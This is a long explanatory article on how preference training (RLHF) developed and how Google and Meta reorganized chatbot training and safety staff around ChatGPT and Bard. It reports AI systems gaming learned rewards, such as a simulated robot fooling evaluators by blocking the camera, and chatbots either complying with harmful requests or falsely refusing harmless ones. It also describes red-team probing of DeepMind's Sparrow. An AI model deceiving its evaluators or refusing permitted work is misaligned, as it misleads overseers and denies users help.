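# How Google and Meta reorganized chatbot training after ChatGPT, and what became of safety researchers' part in it

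## How chatbots are trained on human preferences, and who works on safety

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Meta AI is a language model, a program that continues text. Its maker has trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and much of this training relies on people's judgements of which answer is better. AI safety researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, developed the modern form of the method in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google and Meta needed the method for products, and both companies reorganized. Meta gave chat training to a new product group. Google built its first public chatbot, Bard, in a product team and later handed the underlying model to a merged research laboratory.

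### From predicting text to answering questions

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to help. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, since one assignment often follows another on the web.

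Post-training is everything developers do to a model after this first stage to make it a usable assistant. Ouyang and colleagues post-trained InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

Imitation works only when people can write the answer they want, and writing is slow. Judging answers is easier, so in the next step the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (four answers give six pairs, nine give 36) and used the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as the raters would. Preference training is the part of post-training that uses such judgements.

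The reward model gives every answer a score, $r$. The scores have no unit. They get their meaning from a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so raters are predicted to pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, since only the gap counts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. They also allow for raters sometimes answering at random. If that happens one time in ten,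 0.73 becomes 0.71, and the prediction can't exceed 0.95, however large the gap.

Training the reward model means correcting its scores pair by pair. The error for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A in the example, the error is about 0.31. If the rater picked B, the error is 1.31, and the correction is larger and moves the two scores towards each other. The ratings are noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

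The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### Why developers penalize drift

A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones raters compared, and training a chatbot hard to get a high score tends to produce answers that don't. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives an example from the video game Pong. When the human feedback stopped early in training, the agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth endlessly, because the learned reward was wrongly higher for a rally than for winning a point.

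The usual remedy is to charge the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. In place of the bare score, training maximizes

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability that the chatbot now gives that answer, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability that the starting model would have given it, and $\beta$ a number that the developers choose. Take $\beta = 0.1$ for illustration. If the chatbot has become a thousand times as likely as the starting model to give answer A, the charge is about 0.69, and A's score of 1.2 shrinks to 0.51. At a hundred thousand times as likely, the charge is 1.15. A is then worth 0.05, less than a B that scores 0.2 and involved no drift at all.

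The penalty does not correct for raters' mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The human evaluators approved. The reward model had correctly learned their judgement, which was wrong. The researchers fixed that case by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. There is no such easy fix when a chatbot gives a confident false answer that the rater cannot check.

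Preference training can also damage other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation, a decline they call an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in recovered most of the lost performance, but raising $\beta$ did not.

Later methods generally still need people, or a substitute for them, to say which answer is better, but they use those judgments differently. Direct Preference Optimization, one of the methods *InstructionCP* (2024) reviews, drops the separate reward model and builds the Bradley–Terry formula into the calculation that adjusts the chatbot.

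### A safety method that improves the product

The formula has no term specific to safety. The score reflects whatever the raters preferred under their instructions, which may cover clarity, accuracy, tone or requests for bomb recipes. Developers can also train a separate reward model for each aim. For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained one for preferences and another for broken rules. At Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one for helpfulness and another for safety.

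The people who scaled the method up had safety in mind. Christiano and colleagues worried that a programmer who writes down a goal for a machine will get it slightly wrong, and that the machine will then pursue the wrong goal very well. They demonstrated the method with a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify. A simulated robot learned it from about 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took under an hour of a person's time. OpenAI presented the work as representative of what its safety team did, and Leike and colleagues presented it as part of DeepMind's technical safety research.

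Five years later, OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT. Its contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training of the large version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The comparison favours InstructGPT because OpenAI hired the judges and took most of the prompts from its own customers, but a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, agreed with the first.

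This did not necessarily make the model safe. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so InstructGPT usually did what it was asked, even when the request was harmful. When prompted to write toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. Following instructions more reliably made the model more attractive to both paying customers and people with bad intentions.

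Safety researchers have argued about whether they should have done this work. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own part in it, from 2017 to 2020, against colleagues who thought the research had done more harm than good, because more useful models bring in money and speed up the development of more powerful ones. The disagreement depends partly on whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter on the piece thought they would have, saying that the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI, built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good regardless.

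### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It was a model from the GPT-3.5 series that, as OpenAI (2022) explained, its staff had trained with InstructGPT's methods, adding conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. InstructGPT had been a project of OpenAI's alignment team. The acknowledgements for ChatGPT open with Schulman and include that team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, further down a long list, which fits a method on its way from a safety team into general use. Within a week more than a million people had tried the chatbot, according to Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*

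Google had reason to worry about ChatGPT. Its search engine returned links, and advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Grant and Metz pointed out in The New York Times in December 2022 that people have less reason to click on an advertisement when a chatbot answers their question. They also described a fear that Google's own chatbot would mix fiction with fact or produce hate speech and so damage its brand, a risk that a young company without an established brand did not face. The evidence for Meta is less direct, and shows only that the company wanted to close a gap. In July 2023 Touvron and colleagues, who worked in Meta's new product group, wrote that no openly released model, including Meta's own first LLaMA, was a suitable substitute for products such as ChatGPT. They attributed the difference to heavy training on human preferences.

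### Who "the safety team" is

Grant and Metz reported that Google was reassigning teams from its research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to work on new AI products. Outsiders might call people from either research or Trust and Safety "safety staff", a phrase that covers several quite different jobs.

Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as intended, often by designing training methods. They include the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind that developed RLHF. Responsible-AI staff study bias, harm and fairness, and they advise or review product teams. Google's Ethical AI team, which the researcher Margaret Mitchell helped start, had this role. Launch reviewers assess a finished system before release. They may use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Trust and safety departments developed to handle online content in general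 and deal with rules about what may appear on a company's services, so their work overlaps with that of launch reviewers.

If a chatbot describes nurses as women and surgeons as men, responsible-AI staff would measure how often it does so and for which occupations. Alignment researchers might change the raters' instructions or the reward so that training corrects the habit. A launch reviewer would decide whether the remaining bias is tolerable. A company can do one of these jobs well and the others poorly. InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two standard tests of bias. A report that a company has dissolved its "safety team" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these people were on it.

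### The four tasks

Training a chatbot on human preferences and releasing it to the public involves four tasks. Each later section reports who did them, because job titles are a poor guide to who does the work.

1. Writing the rules. Someone has to set down what counts as a better answer and what the chatbot may say at all; the written version of the latter is the content policy. Small choices show up in the product. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When they asked it what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.
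2. Collecting the ratings. This means hiring raters, instructing them and checking their work. Raters have tastes of their own: OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.
3. Building the reward and training on it. Whoever does this settles how much a harmful answer costs compared with an unhelpful one, how strong the drift penalty is and when to stop.
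4. Deciding on release. Faults remain in any finished chatbot, and they pull in opposite directions. OpenAI conceded at the launch that ChatGPT would sometimes comply with harmful requests, and also that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. When a model turns down a harmless request, the term is a false refusal.

For InstructGPT, one research team handled the first and third tasks and closely supervised the second, answering the contractors' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, the model reflected the researchers' own preferences as well as those of the contractors and, through the prompts, OpenAI's customers.

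## Chatbots built before ChatGPT, 2021 to November 2022

Google, DeepMind and Meta each described a chatbot in 2022, but only DeepMind trained its chatbot with RLHF. Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 were trained to imitate good examples and used filters to catch unsafe answers. Google had forced out the two leaders of its Ethical AI team by early 2021, and Meta moved one group that worked on ethics and disbanded another in the months before ChatGPT appeared.

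### DeepMind's rules and raters

In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues presented Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can search Google. They started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a handwritten sample conversation in which an assistant behaves well. Chinchilla imitated the assistant well enough for raters to start judging its replies.

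The team wrote 23 rules. Some concern usefulness, such as staying on topic and not repeating oneself. Others forbid threats, stereotypes, financial advice or support for conspiracy theories, and several forbid the chatbot to present itself as a person, for example by claiming to have a body or feelings. The prompted model rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so its mistakes showed little about what the rules on harm should cover. The researchers instead drew on published studies of online abuse and the risks of language models, and they consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. They kept each rule short enough to make sense alone, because a rater would work with one at a time.

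Paid raters did two jobs. In adversarial probing, a rater saw a single rule, tried to steer the chatbot into breaking it in conversation, and recorded whether it did. In the other, the rater picked the best of several possible replies, usually four, two of which came with a passage from the web as evidence. The team gathered 14,576 probing conversations and almost 50,000 comparisons. It also reused about 23,000 comparisons from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system for answering questions.

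Writing and testing so many rules takes more work than asking raters whether a chatbot is harmful, so Glaese and colleagues tested whether the extra work was worthwhile. They asked some raters to provoke a breach of one specific rule and others to provoke anything harmful. The second group seldom asked for financial advice, although the instructions listed it as an example. When further raters reviewed the conversations, they agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The general question was still of some use, because at least 19 conversations contained harms that no rule covered.

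A model given the rules also made better use of the data than a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a model that read the rule along with the conversation told them apart correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the plain classifier. With half the data, the rule-reading model still reached 81%.

### Combining two kinds of reward

The team trained preference reward models on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It trained a rule reward model on the probing conversations. This model takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. Both kinds of model started as copies of Chinchilla. Training changed only the last 16 of their 80 layers, so the models could share the rest and fit in memory together.

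Sparrow first learned by imitating replies that raters had preferred and conversations that broke no rule. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, scoring each reply by adding its preference score to the average of its rule scores, after rescaling to make the two comparable. They subtracted a small penalty for length, a large one for bad formatting, and another for moving away from the starting model. Conversations opened with stored questions, fragments of real chats, or awkward medical, legal and sexual questions that the researchers had generated with Chinchilla. Sparrow also played the user, so a conversation could run to 12 statements without a human taking part. The team used each improved model to collect new judgements and then trained again.

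At the moment of answering, the best version of Sparrow drafts eight replies, four with search results and four without, and shows the draft with the highest combined score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + e^{\bar{R}}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $R$ is the draft's preference score, $\bar{R}$ is the average preference score, $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the draft follows rule $i$, and $n$ is the number of rules. The first factor is again the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this draft to an average one.

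Under this formula, Sparrow can choose a popular answer that breaks a rule over an average one that breaks none. Suppose draft A scores one point above average, which makes the first factor 0.73, and the rule model gives a 99% probability that A breaks one of 23 rules and a 0% probability that it breaks any of the others. The second factor is then $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82, and A's combined score is 0.60. Draft B is average and breaks no rules, so it scores 0.50, and Sparrow shows A. If the formula multiplied the probabilities without taking the root, A would score less than 0.01 and Sparrow would show B.

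### How well Sparrow behaved

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow answered a factual question and gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. The figure for the prompted model was 61% when the researchers forced it to search. Raters looked only at the passage Sparrow had found, so an answer they rated as supported could still be false. Some of the researchers therefore checked 100 ordinary conversations against outside sources and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They warned that anyone looking for errors would find them easily.

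The 8% is an average over rules, and training did not help with the five rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a medical claim or a prejudice. The team had also collected less data on rules that might distress raters. And many of the people who compared replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded breaches without knowing it. In a separate test, training on preferences alone made raters like the chatbot much more but also made it break more rules.

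A chatbot can obey a rule against stereotypes in every single reply and still, across many replies, hardly ever mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists. The researchers measured this kind of bias with questions that invite a stereotype, using a score from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it), with 0 as an even balance. On one set of sentences about gender and occupations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On questions where the right answer was that the text didn't give enough information, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the increase seems to come from the trained model answering "I don't know" less often. The scores stayed small, but they rose during training that was meant to make the chatbot safer.

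### Who did what on Sparrow

Glaese and colleagues list their contributions by task, which makes their Sparrow paper the clearest record of who did safety work on a chatbot before ChatGPT. Six people are listed under "Sociotechnical" for curating Sparrow's rules: Laura Weidinger, William Isaac, Lisa Anne Hendricks, John Mellor, Maribeth Rauh and Iason Gabriel. Many of the rules draw on a catalogue of language-model risks of which Weidinger was the first author. Weidinger and Mellor also helped to design and run the collection of ratings, and Rauh helped to build the reinforcement learning.

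Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and John Aslanides built the rule reward model. McAleese and Aslanides also worked on the preference reward models with Maja Trebacz and Vlad Firoiu, and most of these people worked on the reinforcement learning too. Geoffrey Irving supervised the project with Hendricks and McAleese. Irving and Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, had written together about training language models on human preferences and about having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge.

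That older interest explains part of the purpose of Sparrow, an alignment research project in the form of a question-answering service. The researchers chose conversation as the task partly to gain experience using it for supervision. They expected that people judging more capable models would need to talk through difficult cases, with other models pointing out what those people had missed.

The paper lists Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its vice president of research, among its authors as "Research Advisors". DeepMind's leaders therefore knew of the method, and Hassabis would run the merged Google DeepMind from April 2023. The list has no heading for deciding on release. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules would need substantial expansion before any real-world use.

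### LaMDA: labels and filters

Google's own chatbot was larger and came first. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model with 137 billion parameters in January 2022. Its safety rules are based on Google's published AI Principles and fall into three groups: risks of harm, unjust treatment of people, and misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. The last group extends to anything a reader could interpret as a position for or against a political party.

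Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA for this purpose. Some were natural, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others the crowdworker tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Three other people checked each reply, which counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every rule. They judged whether each reply was acceptable, not which of two replies was better, so LaMDA's training involved no preference judgements in the strict sense.

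The researchers next trained LaMDA to predict these labels itself, so that one model both wrote replies and graded them. For each message it produced several candidates and discarded those with a predicted safety below a set threshold. It ranked the rest by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. A dull reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 3.1. A livelier one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 gets 3.5 and wins. Safety does not appear in the sum, so a reply that fails the threshold can't win its place back by being interesting. On this point LaMDA's design was stricter than Sparrow's, where the preference score and the rule scores trade off against each other.

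Such a filter hides some of the model's responses but doesn't change how the model generates them. To change that, the team graded 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue in the same way, kept the 800,000 that passed, and trained LaMDA to imitate them. This was supervised tuning, with no reinforcement learning.

Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety, as one might expect of a program that imitates both safe and unsafe text. Training on the labels improved both, using less than 0.001% as much data as the original training. LaMDA still scored far below the crowdworkers on safety. Thoppilan and colleagues also regretted merging all the rules into one score, which left no way to give some rules more weight than others. Sparrow's separate rule scores addressed this problem eight months later. Thoppilan and colleagues had also noticed that bias can appear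 across many replies, as when a model rarely refers to women as chief executives.

Who did this work is less clear than for Sparrow. The 60 authors include Marian Croak, who then led Google's responsible-AI group, so her group probably took part, but the author list does not show which of the four tasks its members did. Two of the first four authors, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had already left Google. The paper presents LaMDA as a recipe others could use to make versions for particular products, and Google later used a version in Bard.

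### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica at Meta

Meta's researchers wanted the public to judge their chatbot's replies. They argued that paid crowdworkers are expensive and may not want what real users want. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described a chatbot that adults in the United States could try on an open website from August 2022. The researchers built the largest version from OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta had already shared with other researchers, and trained it to imitate human answers in existing collections of dialogue.

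Meta's researchers had trained safe behaviour into BlenderBot 2 itself. For BlenderBot 3, they got better test results with a separate classifier that checked each reply before the user saw it. They added a keyword list as a backup, and fixed messages for self-harm and medical subjects such as covid. The same checks ran on what the user wrote. If the user's message or the chatbot's reply failed them, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject.

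Users could mark a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down and give a reason. In early use they flagged 0.16% of the largest version's replies as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 out of 9,197. This low rate is weak evidence of safety, because users reacted to only about 7% of replies and most users were not trying to cause trouble. When the researchers switched off the filters and fed the model hostile messages designed to provoke bad replies, automatic tools flagged 27.8% of its replies as unsafe, compared with 16.1% for the original BlenderBot on the same test.

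Users often behaved worse than the chatbot. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample of conversations rated 31% of the human messages as bad, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. Learning from such users could make a chatbot worse, so Meta's researchers tested ways of detecting trolls. When half the users were trolls, ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious users and suspicious messages reduced it to 12%. The version on the website had learned from paid crowdworkers, who suggested better search queries and replies. Neither the troll research nor the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had changed it yet, and the ratings were meant for later versions.

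Shuster and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3, which could search the web, more up to date in 82% of comparisons. They found InstructGPT more sensible in 57%, and the two about equally truthful. On this narrow test, Meta's system was not far behind OpenAI's.

*Galactica* (2022) introduced Meta's next language model, a 120-billion-parameter model for organizing scientific knowledge, in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta trained it on selected scientific material, while other developers used text gathered from across the web. On a set of mathematics problems it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. Meta withdrew Galactica amid controversy over the false statements it generated, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative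 Play?*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Careful selection of the training text evidently did not prevent these errors. The same summary reports that the public failures of Galactica and BlenderBot 3 left Meta more cautious.

### Google's ethics staff and DeepMind's distance

Google pushed out the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over fairness in the company's AI research. This account comes from *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Samy Bengio, who had overseen Gebru and Mitchell's work, and several other researchers later left for competitors. The papers on LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Sparrow all cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic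 Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models that Gebru and Mitchell wrote with two colleagues.

Google reorganized the responsible-AI team under Croak, then a vice president of engineering. She promised to double the number of people working on AI ethics and to tie them more closely to the rest of the company. But one former employee told Bloomberg that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that asking to do it had hurt the employee's performance review.

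A separate group under Jen Gennai, called responsible innovation, was in charge of upholding the AI Principles and reviewed products. Reviews were mandatory for research papers, some Google Cloud business, and projects in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Two employees said in 2023 that reviews of most other products were almost entirely voluntary. A product built on a model like LaMDA was therefore not guaranteed a review, even though the AI Principles had supplied LaMDA's training labels.

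Some product staff had the opposite complaint, that Google's public commitment to ethics had made it slow to bring AI to market. One former employee said that before ChatGPT, engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models, and often tested ideas on other companies' models first. Insurance Journal also reported that Google maintained responsible AI was still a top priority. The critics chose to speak to a reporter after the launch of Bard, which may have affected their memory of the earlier period.

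DeepMind and Google both belonged to Alphabet, but their chatbot researchers worked separately. The Sparrow paper lists DeepMind as every author's affiliation and shares no authors with the LaMDA paper. Glaese and colleagues discuss LaMDA as outside work to compare with their own, as they do a chatbot from Anthropic, a rival company, though they used Google's search engine and specialized chips. Alphabet therefore owned a team that had trained a chatbot with RLHF, while the people building Google's chatbot used another method.

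### Meta's two changes in 2022

Meta broke up its central AI organization on 2 June 2022. Jerome Pesenti, who had run it for more than four years, had concluded that a central group struggled to work closely enough with products. He left that month. Meta (2022) announced that it would return ownership of AI systems to the product groups, on condition that they also invested in advancing the technology. The teams that worked on recommendations, advertising and the protection of users moved to product engineering. FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, moved to Reality Labs Research with its mission unchanged, and the Responsible AI organization joined a team called Social Impact.

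Before the reorganization, Responsible AI staff had shared an organization with FAIR. Afterwards, the two reported through different parts of the company. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Meta meant to weaken Responsible AI. Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, was to head a new group of AI managers from across Meta that would review the company's progress in AI.

Three months later Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). The team's name is easily confused with those of the Responsible AI organization and Gennai's group at Google. The team, which Meta vice president Margaret Stewart had set up in 2018, consisted of about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others. It looked for potential harm to society in new products and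 in changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so its work was closer to launch review than to model training. Meta said that it remained committed to the team's aims and that most members would get other jobs in the company, though it did not guarantee jobs for all of them.

Taylor presents the closure as part of Meta's cost-cutting. By then the company had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, its shares had lost more than half their value since January, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had said in July that teams would shrink.

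ChatGPT can't have caused either decision, since OpenAI didn't release it until the end of November 2022. Competition from OpenAI may explain what Meta later did with its chatbot researchers, but Responsible AI and FAIR had already been in separate parts of the company since June.

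## Google's code red and the launch of Bard, December 2022 to May 2023

Google announced Bard, its first public chatbot, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to the first users on 21 March 2023. Employees and thousands of outside contractors wrote, rewrote and rated answers to improve its AI. Two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release, and their director removed the recommendation from their report, according to two people familiar with the process. The press covered that dispute widely, but it was about a model that other people had already trained, and much less is public about who trained it.

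### The code red

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, signaling that the company should treat ChatGPT as an emergency. Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, noted the declaration on 21 December and added that employees had raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting the week before. The reassignments Grant and Metz reported were to last until a conference planned for May. They included Trust and Safety teams, so some staff who normally enforced content rules were now helping to build and release products.

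A Google executive said the technology "can make stuff up" when it is unsure, according to Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. The company also worried about bias and toxic language, and one possible precaution was to limit prototypes to 500,000 users.

The code red extended well beyond one chatbot. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, Google had to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, worked on features of individual products himself. One employee compared the many projects to throwing spaghetti at the wall. Others, on teams already working on generative AI, were glad to finally build products instead of being "just a research thing". A spokesperson said that Google had mainly encouraged employees to test its own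 AI products more.

### Faster reviews

Google's leaders also put pressure on the people who approved new technology. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, describes a meeting between Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, and the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. Walker told them that Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai, the director of the responsible innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the newspaper reviewed. She said Walker called AI the company's priority, asked for the executives' concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

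Google scored each product's readiness for the public in several categories. At a meeting of her group in December, Gennai suggested that the company might not have time to wait for perfection in all of them. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch a product when it came to fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's report does not include a formula for the scores, so 85% does not necessarily mean that 15 in every 100 answers were biased. It also does not include a fairness score for Bard, which Google had not yet announced when Gennai made these remarks about products in general.

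By January 2023, Google had a plan called the "Green Lane" to get AI products approved sooner by the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics, according to a slide presentation described in a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times. Google also planned to let teams that developed AI conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. According to Deccan Herald's version of the same report, the company planned more than 20 new products in 2023 and a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features.

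The Decoder reports that Google made an exception for chatbot search, where it meant to keep a higher standard by paying particular attention to correct information and blocking certain words to avoid hate speech. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* notes that Google later stressed that Bard was a separate product and not search, so it's unclear whether the higher standard applied to Bard.

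Google and its parent company, Alphabet, cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, including at least three on the responsible-AI team, one of them the head of governance and programs. These were a small share of the layoffs, and the number alone is little evidence of what the team could still do. But Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics staff, and it was now losing some of that staff while planning its largest set of AI launches.

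El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a part-time research scientist, resigned from Google in February. He had co-written a paper arguing on mathematical grounds that a very large model cannot be both robust and private. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, so he published it through his university instead. He cited "research censorship" as one of his reasons for leaving.

### The announcement

Google presented Bard on 6 February, one day before Microsoft planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. In Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai said Bard would start with a lightweight version of LaMDA. The smaller model needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback. Pichai promised to combine that feedback with the company's own testing.

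Google's advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who ran the product, later called this "an innocent mistake" in an interview with WIRED, according to Quartz. She also said the company had been asking for "quality over speed, but fast". In the week of the announcement, an employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that Google had moved up its AI project deadlines.

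Some employees wanted to stop the launch. In February, about a month before it, one wrote in an internal message group that Bard was "worse than useless" and should not be released. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted one another or got simple facts badly wrong.

### How Google tuned Bard

According to Google's *An overview of Bard*, Bard selected its answers much as LaMDA had, by discarding drafts that failed a safety check and ranking the rest by quality. Such a check can remove only the drafts it classifies as unsafe, and it may classify a fluent false statement as safe.

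Google asked its employees to help improve Bard's drafts, and Pichai wanted them to spend two to four hours on it, Search Engine Land reports. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, sent out instructions for rewriting Bard's poor answers. The new answers should be neutral in tone and free of opinions, and they should not presume anything about people from their race, religion, politics or similar categories. They should not describe Bard as a person or suggest that it had emotions, which DeepMind had also forbidden in its rules for Sparrow. As an incentive, the ten leading contributors from Raghavan's organization would get to give him their feedback directly, according to 9to5Google.

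Raghavan excluded some subjects from the rewriting. If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or wrote something hateful or abusive, employees were supposed to click "thumbs down" and leave the answer as it was. A thumbs down records a failure but, unlike a rewritten answer, doesn't give the model a good example to imitate. The exercise therefore produced examples for everyday questions but only thumbs-down ratings for the subjects where Bard could do the most harm. Google had good reason not to let untrained employees write medical advice, but someone else then had to supply the missing examples.

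After the launch, users became another source of feedback. Bard offered three responses to each question and asked how useful they were, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. If a user liked one response and disliked another, a developer could use the two as a comparison pair to train a reward model, though the feature alone doesn't prove that Google did so.

The clearest statement about preference training is in a later version of Google's overview, from October 2023. It describes human reviewers who assess Bard's responses and evaluators who write better ones in line with a set of policies. Google then uses these rewritten responses as training data. The overview also lists RLHF as a method for improving Bard, but Bard ran on a different model by then, so this doesn't show whether Google had used RLHF on the version the public first saw. At the March launch, Google's *Try Bard and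 share your feedback* referred to "human feedback and evaluation", which could equally mean RLHF or rewriting and testing.

### The contract raters

Thousands of people working for contractors such as Appen and Accenture also judged answers for Google's AI products. They could earn as little as $14 an hour, Bloomberg reported in July (Alba, 2023, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*). Six current contract workers described the job, and Bloomberg obtained some of their instructions.

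The workers said that AI-related tasks began arriving as early as January, before Google announced Bard. One Appen employee had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance. Developers use comparisons of this kind to train reward models. Other tasks asked whether an answer contained evidence that a reader could verify. The guidelines listed six points for judging helpfulness, including how specific, recent and coherent an answer was, and also required raters to look for harmful or misleading content.

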